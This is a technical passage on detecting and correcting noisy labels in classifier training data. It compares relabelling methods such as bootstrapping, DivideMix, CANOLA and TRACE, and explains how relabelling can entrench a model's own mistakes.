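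Held-out predictions didn't consistently help. With paired noise on CIFAR-10, the margin at the last epoch missed 11.7% of the errors when the network had trained on the examples and 29.1% when it hadn't. The researchers had stopped training at the best validation accuracy, before the network could memorise much, and the networks used for held-out predictions saw less data. On the least noisy human labels, held-out predictions did slightly better, missing 29.9% of the errors compared with 33.4%. Someone who can record the probabilities at every epoch may therefore be able to average over the epochs of one training run instead of using cross-validation. Confident learning, however, usually did need held-out predictions. On the least noisy human labels, the confident joint missed 52.5% of the errors with them and 80.4% without.

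Even the best method missed 28% of the label errors in Clothing1M and 33% in Food-101N, both web datasets, compared with 7% in CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports the same kind of gap for models that locate objects in images, where methods for detecting label errors that were designed on artificial errors struggled to find real ones. Results on artificial noise are therefore best read as an upper limit on how well a method will do on a real dataset.

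A ranking still needs a cut-off before labels can be changed automatically. LiNC, the method for medical images, gives each training example a trust value that starts at 1. The value falls when the loss on the given label exceeds the entropy of the prediction, which measures how undecided the model is. For the dog photograph labelled "fox", the loss of about 1.6 exceeds the entropy of 0.81, so its trust value falls. If the label were "dog", the loss would be lower than the entropy and the trust value would rise, unless it was already at its maximum of 1.

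After five epochs, LiNC fits three bell curves to the trust values and changes only the labels in the lowest group. Moturu and colleagues found that using two groups tended to overcorrect borderline cases, so they added a third group whose labels stay unchanged. On abdominal scans with 20% symmetric noise, the trust value had an AUC of 0.98, against 0.91 for the best of seven older scores and 0.87 for area under the margin. That comparison covers one dataset with artificial noise, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would rank labels from real annotators.

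## Removing, down-weighting or replacing a suspect label

A practitioner can keep a suspect label, remove the example, give the example less weight in training, replace the label, or train on a mixture of the label and the model's prediction. These options differ in how strongly the example pushes the network towards the given label.

Suppose an image has the label "fox", and the network gives it probabilities of 0.80 for dog, 0.15 for fox and 0.05 for cow. Each derivative in the table is again the predicted probability minus the target, so a negative value means training raises that class's score.

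| Choice | Target (dog, fox, cow) | Derivative, dog | Derivative, fox | Derivative, cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "fox" | 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 | −0.85 | 0.05 |
| Remove the image | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep "fox" at a weight of 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.16 | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Replace with "dog" | 1, 0, 0 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Soft mixture, 0.8 on the label | 0.16, 0.83, 0.01 | 0.64 | −0.68 | 0.04 |
| Hard mixture, 0.8 on the label | 0.20, 0.80, 0 | 0.60 | −0.65 | 0.05 |
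| Hard mixture, 0.2 on the label | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Here, only replacing the label raises the dog score, which helps if the image shows a dog and does harm if it shows a fox.

### Mixing the label with the prediction

The mixtures in the table come from Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*. Their training target is

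target = β × given label + (1 − β) × prediction

The soft version uses the predicted probabilities, and the hard version gives all of the prediction's share to the most probable class.

With β = 0.8, the soft mixture's derivatives are exactly 0.8 times those for keeping the label, whatever the image, because subtracting the mixture from the prediction leaves β × (prediction − label). If β is the same for every image and the target stays fixed during each step, the soft mixture therefore has almost the same effect as lowering the learning rate by 20%. The hard mixture does change the direction of training. With a weight of 0.2 on the label, the push towards "fox" falls from 0.85 to 0.05, and the dog score stops moving.

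The target in Reed and colleagues' soft loss changes with the prediction. Differentiating through the target adds a term to the gradient that makes the network more confident in the class it already rates most likely. For the fox image with β = 0.8, that term is about −0.06 for dog, 0.04 for fox and 0.02 for cow, so it pushes the prediction slightly towards "dog".

The hard version was more accurate in their experiments. They corrupted the labels of handwritten digits so that each digit always turned into the same wrong digit. The best β was 0.8 for the hard version and 0.95 for the soft one, which was only slightly more accurate than ordinary training. On photographs of faces labelled with emotions, accuracy was 85.3% with ordinary training, 85.6% with the soft mixture and 86.8% with the hard one. The gain was much larger when labels were missing. The hard version raised average precision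 from 30.9% to 44.6% for a detector that finds people in photographs where annotators had not marked everyone.

A single β gives every label the same weight, however likely it is to be wrong. If the model predicts "dog" for a correctly labelled fox, the hard mixture weakens that label as much as it would a wrong one. Most later methods set the weight separately for each image.

### Lost examples and new errors

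In the previous section's example, 10% of the 10,000 images have wrong labels and the model is 95% accurate. The model disputes 1,444 labels. Removing those images leaves 8,556, of which only about six have wrong labels. Replacing the disputed labels with the model's predictions keeps all 10,000 images, but 500 of them have wrong labels.

Removal looks far better by this count, but the count leaves out a drawback. Removal keeps only labels that agree with the model, so it discards the 450 images on which the label was right and the model was wrong, which are the ones a new model could have learned something from. Replacement handles these 450 worse, because it changes each correct label to the model's wrong prediction. However, it also corrects the labels of 950 images that removal would discard.

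*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* lists the loss of hard but useful examples as a general weakness of removing suspect examples. Gong, Bin and colleagues (2022) note in *Synergistic Network Learning and Label Correction for Noise-Robust Image Classification* that too few examples may remain at high noise rates. If 80% of 50,000 images are mislabeled, even perfect removal leaves only 10,000. Removal can still help considerably at moderate noise rates, as it did for confident learning on CIFAR-10.

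Lowering a suspect example's weight reduces its influence on training without removing it entirely. If a photo of a dog is labelled "fox", a lower weight means the example trains the model less strongly to predict "fox", but it doesn't train the model to predict "dog".

Some images belong to none of a dataset's classes. If there is no raccoon class, a photograph of a raccoon labelled "fox" gets another wrong label when the model's prediction replaces the old one. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates such images from ordinary label errors by showing the network two altered versions of each image. If the two predictions differ widely, the method treats the image as belonging to none of the classes. The network then learns from the image only that it does not show a particular class, for example that the raccoon is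 not a cow. For ordinary label errors, the method uses a set of candidate classes instead of a single label.

It is also possible to keep every label and correct the classifier's output afterwards. Bae, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *From Noisy Prediction to True Label*, do this for classifiers that they can't retrain. For each image they estimate how likely each true class is, given the class that the classifier predicts. Suppose a classifier trained on mislabelled wolves gives an image 0.55 for dog and 0.45 for wolf. If similar images predicted "dog" are wolves 70% of the time, and those predicted "wolf" are wolves 95% of the time, the corrected probability of a wolf is

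0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.81

The estimates start from a vote among similar training images on which the classifier is confident, so they may be wrong where the classifier is confident but mistaken. The method also leaves the label errors in the dataset, so it doesn't help someone who needs clean labels for another purpose.

### Relabelling the whole dataset

Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, went further than mixing. They argued that the original labels do damage if they stay in the target until the end, so they replaced all of them. On CIFAR-10 the method works like this:

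1. Train on the given labels with a high learning rate for 70 epochs.
2. After each further epoch, replace every label with the network's average predicted probabilities over the last ten epochs.
3. After 200 epochs, train a new network from scratch on the final labels.

A high learning rate delays memorisation. With a learning rate of 0.2, the network kept its test accuracy for 120 epochs, while at 0.02 it gradually fitted the wrong labels.

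Replacing labels with predictions causes two problems, and the method adds a term to the loss for each. First, a network could reach zero loss by giving every image the same class and relabelling all the images to match, so one term penalises predictions whose average over a batch departs from the expected class proportions. Tanaka and colleagues note that the batch-average approximation breaks down when there are many classes or the class sizes are very uneven. Second, when the target equals the prediction, the loss has a derivative of zero and training stalls, so the other term rewards confident predictions, which lets training continue.

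Relabelling works poorly if it starts before the network has learned anything, because the network then overwrites the labels with its own noisy predictions. With 70% of the labels replaced by random draws, validation accuracy was 38.0% when relabelling started at epoch 0, 84.7% at epoch 50 and 86.1% at epoch 100.

Whether the new labels were soft or hard made little difference in the end. Soft labels led to 86.0% test accuracy, against 85.7% for hard ones, but the hard version needed a limit of 500 changes per epoch to do that well. Soft labels also record how far to trust each correction. In a test with 40% class-dependent noise, Tanaka and colleagues grouped the final labels by their highest probability:

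| Highest probability in the new label | Images | New labels that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 27,046 | 99.8 |
| 0.95–0.99 | 8,647 | 96.9 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 3,484 | 91.3 |
| Below 0.90 | About 5,800 | 73.1 |

Someone who wants to use the corrected dataset could therefore accept the top group automatically and send the bottom one to a reviewer.

The method was weaker against errors that follow visible features. Tanaka and colleagues made a set of labels by clustering images by a pretrained network's features, and 62.5% of these labels were right. The network trained on them fit the mistakes easily, so it changed too few of them. Test accuracy was lower than with randomly corrupted labels, even though more of the random labels were wrong.

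### Correcting only some of the labels

SELFIE (2019), by Hwanjun Song, Minseok Kim and Jae-Gil Lee, combines removal and replacement. It trains on examples with small losses and on examples whose labels it can correct because the network's predictions for them are consistent. If the network has predicted "dog" for an image labelled "fox" in nearly all recent epochs, the label becomes "dog". If the predictions keep switching between "dog" and "fox", the image stays out of training for now.

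Gong and colleagues use agreement between two networks instead of consistency over time. Every 50 epochs, they look for images with a large loss on the given label and very similar predictions from both networks, and they change a label only if both networks predict the same class. If a round can change more than 5% of the labels, they then retrain both networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, this reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 82.1% when labels were corrected continuously and 82.8% without the retraining. Both variants also ended with fewer correct labels.

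DivideMix (2020) takes a different route, and many later methods build on it. It discards doubtful labels but keeps the images. Before each epoch it sorts the training examples by loss, using the two bell curves mentioned earlier. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of examples lie under a curve centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 40% under a curve centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A loss of 0.3 is two standard deviations from both centres. Its chance of belonging to the low-loss curve is then

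(0.6/0.1) / (0.6/0.1 + 0.4/0.2) = 0.75

If this chance is high enough, the method mixes the example's label with the prediction. It uses the chance as β, so this label would have a weight of 0.75. If the chance is too low, the method drops the label and uses the prediction alone.

According to Fan and Li, methods of this kind make the prediction by averaging the outputs of two networks and sharpening the result, which moves it closer to a single class. If sharpening squares each probability and rescales them to sum to 1, the fox image's 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.96, 0.03 and 0.00. A network trained on this target raises the dog score slightly, so the image contributes to training again.

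DivideMix trains two networks and has each one sort the examples for the other, because a network that sorts its own training data tends to reinforce its own mistakes. DivideMix also uses mixup and trains on several altered copies of each image. Sun and colleagues point out that computing the loss of every example before each epoch takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

### Relabelling after the loss has settled

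Tanaka's results show the danger of relabelling too early, but waiting too long lets the model memorise wrong labels. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents CANOLA, which aims to make late relabelling safe by accounting for the noise during training.

One method begins by training two models, the first on all the examples and the second only on a growing set of examples whose labels seem right. At first, an example joins this set if the first model's prediction matches its label. Later, both models' predictions must match it. The second model's probabilities then give an estimate of the transition matrix.

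The second model now trains on the whole dataset. Its predictions pass through the matrix before the comparison with the given labels, which changes the effect of a wrong label. Take the earlier transition matrix, in which annotators label 14% of dogs, 79% of foxes and 1% of cows "fox". The model expects the label "fox" on our image with probability

0.80 × 0.14 + 0.15 × 0.79 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.231

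Nearly half of this comes from the possibility that the image shows a dog. Differentiating the loss gives an effective target of 0.48 for dog and 0.51 for fox, so the push towards "fox" falls from 0.85 to 0.36. This target is also a mixture of label and prediction, but the known error rates set the proportions.

Once the training loss has settled, CANOLA updates the labels:

new label = α × prediction + (1 − α) × old label

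With α = 0.8, the label of the image marked "fox" becomes 0.64 dog, 0.32 fox and 0.04 cow, so "dog" has the largest share after one round. With α = 0.5, "fox" is still ahead after the first round, by 0.575 to 0.40, and "dog" passes it in the second if the prediction stays the same. With a smaller α, the model therefore has to predict "dog" more than once before the label changes. The whole procedure then repeats, and the gains level off after about ten rounds. A high α worked best on a dataset with 36% wrong labels, while any value from 0.5 to 0.8 did well on one with 19%.

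Nguyen and colleagues tested the method mostly on labels generated by programs such as language models. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels before and after correction. Docta takes a vote among similar examples, SELC blends labels with early predictions, and SiDyP uses a generative model to refine candidate labels drawn from similar examples.

| Dataset and source of labels | Before | Docta (voting) | SELC | SiDyP | CANOLA |
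|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news articles), language model | 19.0 | 22.1 | 19.0 | 29.9 | 16.3 |
| AG News, automatically written rules | 44.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 29.8 | 16.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers (questions), language model | 40.0 | 48.4 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 35.9 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images), language model | 35.9 | 33.7 | 35.2 | 29.7 | 21.2 |
| Clothing1M sample, sellers' text | 38.3 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 28.5 |

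The rival methods sometimes made the labels worse, by as much as 11 percentage points. CANOLA never did, but it left more than a quarter of the Clothing1M labels wrong. Soft updates mattered more than they had for Tanaka. On RESISC45, hard updates left 28.7% of the labels wrong and soft updates left 21.2%.

Fewer wrong labels did not always produce a better model. In one test on OrganAMNIST, a set of medical scans showing different organs, CANOLA reduced the share of wrong labels from 27.6% to 21.5%. But a classifier trained on the corrected labels scored 75.1 on macro-F1, which weights all classes equally, while one trained on the original labels scored 80.4. In another test on these scans, CANOLA and Docta both left 14.8% of the labels wrong, but the classifier scored 82.7 with CANOLA's labels and 87.1 with Docta's. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it matters which examples a method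 corrects. A likely reason is that the remaining errors repeat the correcting model's mistakes, which a classifier learns more easily than scattered ones.

CANOLA was also compared with DivideMix, using the same small classifier for both. With original labels from a language model, the small classifier scored higher on all five datasets when trained on CANOLA's labels. An ordinary classifier's labels had fewer errors than the language model's on all but one dataset, and with those labels DivideMix did better on three of the five.

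### Correcting with a small clean set

With a few thousand trusted labels, a small network can instead learn to correct labels. It takes an image's internal features and its given label, and outputs a better label. Training examples are hard to find because a trusted image usually has a correct label but no noisy one.

Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, give the classifier two outputs. One predicts the corrected label, and the other predicts the label that annotators would have given, mistakes included. They run the second output on images with trusted labels and pair each simulated noisy label with the true one. A correction network learns from 80% of these pairs, then relabels the noisy dataset. The classifier trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats every five epochs after a 40-epoch warm-up.

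The remaining 20% of the trusted images guard against a bad round of corrections. The final label is a weighted average of the given label and every round's correction, with weights chosen to minimise the loss on these images. The ideal weights can't do worse on average than the given labels or any single round, since one option is to give the best of these all the weight. In practice the weights are estimated from 1,000 images, or only 200 when the trusted set is smaller, so this is only approximately true.

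The averaging matters most when trusted labels are scarce. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100 at the end of training.

| Trusted images | Noise | Latest correction only | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% symmetric | 66.1 | 68.5 |
| 5,000 | 60% symmetric | 47.1 | 50.7 |
| 5,000 | 60% feature-dependent | 55.2 | 55.0 |
| 1,000 | 20% symmetric | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| 1,000 | 60% symmetric | 21.5 | 43.5 |

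With 5,000 trusted images and 60% symmetric noise, a correction network also reached only 28.3% when given the classifier's final probabilities instead of internal features. On Clothing1M, the full method reached 80.2%, or 78.2% with a tenth of the trusted labels, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training.

Meta label correction uses the trusted set more directly. As Nguyen and Ta (2026) describe in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, the classifier takes several training steps on the corrected labels, and its loss on the trusted images then measures how well the corrections worked. The correction network updates its weights to reduce that loss. This takes a lot of computation because it requires working out how a change in the labels would have altered the classifier's training. Other methods use the same idea to learn a weight for each example.

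Nguyen and Ta first tried an approximation that needs less computation because it skips this calculation. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, test accuracy dropped significantly because the correction network no longer received any signal from the trusted images. Their final method restores a balance between clean and noisy data with a similar amount of computation. Lin and colleagues avoid the calculation because their correction network trains on its own. On Clothing1M, their method took 0.55 hours per epoch, against 3.0 and 3.5 for two methods based on meta-learning.

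### Results on human labels

Fan and Li compare several of these methods on the human labels of CIFAR-N. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for an 18-layer network. JoCoR, like Co-teaching, trains two networks on small-loss examples without correcting any labels. RoLR mixes labels with predictions, ANNE uses similar images to select which labels to trust, and NegScale is an earlier method by Fan and Li. TRACE, which they add to other methods, evaluates the label and the prediction separately before mixing them.

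| Method | CIFAR-10N "aggregate" | CIFAR-10N, one worker | CIFAR-10N "worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.8 | 83.8 | 67.7 | 47.8 |
| Co-teaching | 89.9 | 87.8 | 62.3 | 40.5 |
| JoCoR | 90.6 | 88.8 | 66.7 | 40.1 |
| DivideMix | 93.2 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 55.2 |
| RoLR | 95.4 | 94.9 | 92.3 | 62.3 |
| NegScale | 96.6 | 96.2 | 93.5 | 66.3 |
| ANNE | 96.2 | 95.7 | 93.0 | 66.0 |
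| ANNE with TRACE | 96.8 | 96.2 | 93.5 | 66.6 |

Training only on small-loss examples helped when fewer than a fifth of the labels were wrong. When 40% were wrong, it did worse than ordinary training, by seven points on CIFAR-100N. That dataset has 500 images per class, so dropping 40% leaves about 300, and some of those still have wrong labels that were easy for the network to fit.

The methods that keep all the images do much better, but the linear classifier on DINOv2 features, which makes no correction for the noise, scored higher than they did on both the "worst" labels and CIFAR-100N. It had the advantage of a network pretrained on far more images.

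### How much of the gain comes from correction

DivideMix beats ordinary training by 21.5 points on the "worst" labels, but it also adds a second network, mixup and extra copies of each image. Fan and Li also average accuracy over the last ten epochs, by which time an ordinary network has memorised many wrong labels, so part of the gap would disappear if ordinary training stopped earlier.

Tanaka and colleagues' experiments allow a cleaner estimate because they used the same simple image alterations with and without label correction. They also recorded the accuracy of ordinary training at its best epoch, chosen on held-out images. The first column gives the share of CIFAR-10 labels replaced with labels drawn at random from all ten classes.

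| Labels redrawn | Ordinary training, last epoch | Ordinary training, best epoch | Joint optimisation, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72.2 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| 50% | 55.3 | 85.0 | 89.8 |
| 70% | 36.6 | 78.4 | 86.0 |
| 90% | 20.4 | 41.1 | 58.3 |

With half the labels redrawn, joint optimisation gains 34.5 points over the last epoch of ordinary training. Stopping ordinary training at the right time would have recovered 29.7 points, so relabelling and the second round of training add about five. Their contribution grows with the noise, reaching 7.6 points when 70% of labels are redrawn.

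Gong and colleagues' method resembles JoCoR with label correction added, so it allows a similar comparison. On CIFAR-10 it beat JoCoR by 6.2 points with 50% symmetric noise, but by only about one point with 20% or 80%, and by half a point with 40% class-dependent noise. At 80% the networks were less than 30% accurate, so they produced few good corrections.

Refining how a method mixes labels and predictions gives smaller gains. Adding TRACE to DivideMix, RoLR or ANNE changed only that step and raised accuracy on the human labels by 0.5 to 0.6 points on average. Augmentation can help far more when noise is heavy, as mixup did for early-learning regularisation.

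Differences in implementation can also outweigh differences between methods. On Clothing1M, Fan and Li list DivideMix at 74.8% accuracy, while Gong and colleagues got 68.2% with their own implementation. Gong and colleagues trained on the full set of images without balancing the classes, which may explain part of the difference.

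## How relabelling can write the model's mistakes into the data

CANOLA sometimes left a dataset with fewer wrong labels but still produced a worse classifier. Relabelling replaces annotators' mistakes with the model's, and the model's mistakes follow a pattern that the next model can learn. These mistakes depend on the image, and Oyen and colleagues found that the worst form of such errors was harmful at noise rates of only 10% or 20%. A model that trains on its own predictions can also become more confident in its mistakes with each round, which researchers call confirmation bias.

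### How a mistake becomes a label

For example, a photograph of a fox might have the correct label "fox", but the model gives it probabilities of 0.80 for dog, 0.15 for fox and 0.05 for cow, perhaps because the fox is black. An automatic rule changes the label to "dog", and training continues. The figures after further training are invented.

| | Before relabelling | After relabelling | After further training |
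|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the dataset | fox | dog | dog |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Loss on the recorded label | 1.90 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Disagreement | yes | no | no |

The image's loss is now one of the smallest in the dataset, so any method that treats small-loss examples as clean will accept its label. The training that raised the predicted probability of "dog" for this image also raised it for similar-looking foxes, some of which may be relabelled in the next round. A search for disagreements between the model and the labels will miss the image unless the original label was kept.

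Sharpening speeds this up. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for three classes, the method squares and rescales them to make each new target, and the network fits every target exactly. After five rounds, the first class has a probability of 0.986 without any new evidence. Real networks fit their targets less exactly, and correct labels on similar images help counteract the mistake, so some errors are undone.

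### Experiments on confirmation bias

The effect is easiest to see in semi-supervised learning, where a few examples have trusted labels and the model labels the rest. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 500 or 4,000 labelled images. They used only those images for the first ten epochs. They then added the unlabelled images, using the network's predicted probabilities for each image as its training target and updating the targets after every epoch. The table gives the percentage error on 5,000 held-out images.

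| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels, no safeguards | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 trusted images in each batch of 100 | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

Training on the labelled images alone gave test errors of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. That baseline used some extra regularisation, so the comparison is rough, but the same procedure appears to have raised the error with 500 labels and lowered it a lot with 4,000. The main difference is how often the network was wrong when it began labelling.

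Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network was about the images it got wrong. This certainty rose sharply during training, and both safeguards reduced it. Mixup blends labels, so the network seldom trains on a target that assigns all the probability to one class. Adding trusted images to each batch matters because 500 labels otherwise amount to about one image per batch of 100, and the network's own predictions supply the other 99 targets. Using too many trusted images also increased the error, which rose to 19.4% with 64 per batch, probably because the network saw the same 500 images too often.

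The safeguards don't carry over reliably from one network to another. With 500 labels and both safeguards, a 28-layer network had an error of 29.5%, which Arazo and colleagues attribute to stronger confirmation bias. Adding light dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and random colour changes cut the error to 10.9%.

The early rounds seem to matter most. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training. Better pseudo-labels helped more when the method added them early. Nguyen and colleagues start CANOLA late for a related reason, as updating labels every epoch exposes them to unstable early predictions.

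Noisy labels can start the same process. In *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tracked DivideMix's predictions on CIFAR-10 after redrawing 90% of the labels at random, which makes about 81% of them wrong. At every epoch, they sorted the training images by whether the prediction matched the true label, a wrong given label, or neither. DivideMix repeated few of the wrong given labels because it drops suspect ones. But throughout training, it predicted a class that was neither the true class nor the given label for a large share of images.

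Anyone checking that run for memorised labels would have found little to worry about. Some lasting errors are unavoidable when only 19% of labels are right, so their presence doesn't prove that the model reinforced them. But many of these errors were avoidable. Robust LR (RoLR in the earlier table), a method by Chen and colleagues, left far fewer wrong corrections on the same kind of noise and reached 92.8% test accuracy, against 75.4% for DivideMix.

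One warning sign is that the model disagrees less and less often with the current training labels while its agreement with the given labels on held-out data has stopped improving. The model is then fitting its own corrections without learning more about the classes.

### Errors that the model and the label share

In the fox example, the model's prediction initially disagreed with the label, and the rule resolved the disagreement incorrectly. If the model has already learned an annotator's mistake, its prediction matches the wrong label, so there is no disagreement for the rule to resolve.

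This was common among the CIFAR-100N images from Fan and Li in the first section. A loss-based score had rated these images at least 65% likely to have the right label, yet only 74.7% of their pseudo-labels were right. When an image was mislabelled, its pseudo-label repeated the wrong label 99.7% of the time. Of all the pseudo-labels in the group, 19.2% were wrong with high confidence, so about three quarters of the wrong ones would have passed a confidence test.

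The number of errors that stay hidden can be calculated from their figures for TRACE, their own improved method. The second row below is the totals for all 20,100 mislabelled images minus the first row.

| Mislabelled CIFAR-100N images | Number | Pseudo-label is right | Pseudo-label repeats the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given label rated unreliable | 9,993 | 60% | 5% |
| Given label not rated unreliable | 10,107 | about 2% | about 98% |

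The ratings were very precise, since only 473 correctly labelled images were rated unreliable. But half of the label errors went undetected, and the model had learned nearly all of those. Adopting the pseudo-label for every image would cut the noise rate from 40% to about 29%, and most of the remaining errors would be wrong labels that the model also predicts.

Fan and Li found a similar pattern in 800 images from Clothing1M. Among those rated clean, the pseudo-label matched the given label 93% of the time and was right 80% of the time. The 80% is approximate because they had no verified labels and judged correctness against a language model's answers.

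To see where in a network the mistakes appear, they compared each mislabelled image's internal features with two averages, one for the class in its given label and one for its true class. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, 29.0% of the mislabelled images were closer to the wrong class in the first group of layers of an 18-layer network, and 99.7% were in the last group. On CIFAR-100, the share rose from 28.3% to 98.9%. Two other large networks behaved the same way, but in MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, only 21% of the mislabelled images were closer to the wrong class in the last group on CIFAR-10.

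This supports Li and colleagues' finding that a network that has memorised its labels moves the images away from their true class. Corrections can still work under such noise. With the same 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, 96% of RoLR's pseudo-labels were right, because RoLR is built to keep the network from fitting the wrong labels.

### Scoring the label and its replacement separately

Most methods that mix the given label with a prediction weight them by a single score, the estimated chance that the given label is right. If the score is 0.2, the prediction gets a weight of 0.8, however unlikely it is to be right. Fan and Li show that putting more weight on the prediction improves the mix of right and wrong training signals only if the prediction is more likely to be right than the given label. If the given label has a 20% chance of being right and the prediction has a 10% chance, the label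 is probably wrong, but moving weight to the prediction makes the mix worse.

TRACE therefore gives each source its own score. The score for the given label is a weighted average of the loss-based estimate (70%) and a measure of stability (30%). To measure stability, TRACE computes how similar each image's features are to those of other images in the batch, and checks how much these similarities change from one group of layers to the next. Large changes lower the score, because wrong labels distort the later layers most. TRACE halves this score if the two networks predict different classes. The score for the replacement label is the highest probability in the networks' averaged and sharpened prediction.

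With a for the first score and s for the second, the weights are

weight on the given label = a

weight on the prediction = b = (1 − a) × s

The training target uses the weights a and b divided by their sum. That sum also sets how much the image counts in training, with a minimum of 0.2. The table shows a suspect label with a = 0.2.

| Method | Share of target from the given label | Share from the prediction | Strength of the image in training |
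|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| TRACE, prediction scored 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| TRACE, prediction scored 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

When neither source looks reliable, TRACE mostly reduces the image's influence, whereas the single-score method trains on the doubtful prediction at full strength.

Adding TRACE to existing methods improves accuracy only slightly. Across ten kinds of artificial noise, it raised the average accuracy of four methods by 0.6 to 1.2 points. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, it raised RoLR from 74.7% to 76.2%. Fan and Li attribute about 1.15 points of this gain to the better score for the given label and 0.24 to the separate score for the prediction, the idea that gives the method its name. The rest came from the change in training strength.

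The pseudo-labels improved more than the test accuracy did. On the same data, the share of pseudo-labels that were confidently wrong fell from 8.9% to 6.2%. Among the mislabelled images that each method rated unreliable, TRACE's pseudo-labels were right for 84.7% and RoLR's for 72.9%, though the two methods chose different images. On CIFAR-100N the figures were 60.4% and 59.7%, and accuracy over all pseudo-labels fell slightly, from 71.9% to 71.2%.

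The gain on the human labels is probably so small because most of the damage there comes from errors that the model shares with the labels. When the model predicts the same wrong class as the given label, TRACE gives that label a high score and keeps it, and scoring the prediction separately can't help.

### Human errors and artificial ones

Tests on artificial noise make relabelling look safer than it is. Fan and Li report the accuracy of RoLR's pseudo-labels over the whole training set.

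| Labels | Wrong labels (%) | Pseudo-labels that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 20 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 50 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 80 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10N, "aggregate" | 9 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 40 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric noise | 50 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40 | 71.9 |

Labels with 9% human errors gave pseudo-labels about as good as labels with 50% random errors did. The "worst" human labels gave poorer pseudo-labels than labels with 80% random errors. This is because people repeat the same mistakes, while random errors favour no class and so largely cancel out.

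Human errors also depend on the image. Wei and colleagues isolated that effect with the artificial labels from the first section, which have the same transition matrix as the human labels. The table shows how many points of test accuracy each method lost when it was trained on the human labels instead. A negative number means it did better on them.

| Method | CIFAR-10N "aggregate" | CIFAR-10N "worst" | CIFAR-100N |
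|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.35 | 9.00 | 1.20 |
| Correction with an estimated transition matrix | 4.30 | 7.08 | −0.14 |
| Co-teaching+ | 0.89 | 2.63 | −0.61 |
| DivideMix | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Early-learning regularisation | −0.78 | −1.64 | 1.05 |

On CIFAR-10, the dependence of label errors on the image lowers accuracy substantially for ordinary training. It lowers accuracy nearly as much for a method that corrects with one matrix, because a single matrix can't describe errors that vary from image to image. DivideMix and early-learning regularisation lose little accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the difference is about a point or less for all five methods, so those labels seem to be difficult mostly because of which classes people confuse.

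Some of those confusions are severe. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label from workers was wrong. They chose "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times, although each class has 500 images. Most datasets have unknown true class sizes, but a rough estimate can be enough to spot a class that annotators overuse.

Wei and colleagues also found that a 34-layer network trained with cross-entropy memorised wrong human labels more readily than artificial ones with the same transition matrix. They counted an image as memorised once the network gave any class a probability above 95%. They attribute the difference to people's tendency to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. A warm-up period tuned on artificial noise is therefore likely to be too long for human labels.

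### Rare classes and hard examples

A model's mistakes are spread unevenly across classes. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images includes 100 of a rare class, all correctly labelled. Of the other 9,900 images, 495 have wrong labels. The model recognises 60 of the rare images and mistakes the other 40 for common ones. It mistakes 20 of the common images for the rare class and classifies the rest correctly.

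Relabelling every disagreement cuts the number of wrong labels from 495 to 60, lowering the noise rate from about 5% to 0.6%. But the rare class loses 40 of its 100 correct labels, and a quarter of the 80 images now labelled as that class show something else. A new model therefore has fewer correct examples of the rare class to learn from. If each further round kept 60% of the remaining correct labels in that class, 36 would be left after the second round and 22 after the third.

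This damage is hard to see in the overall noise rate, but it shows in the share of labels changed in each class. Here relabelling changes 40% of the rare labels and about 5% of the others. A high share is a reason to look at the images, but it doesn't prove that the changes are wrong. In the earlier skin-lesion example, four out of five images labelled as the rarest condition would have shown something else, so changing most of those labels would have been right.

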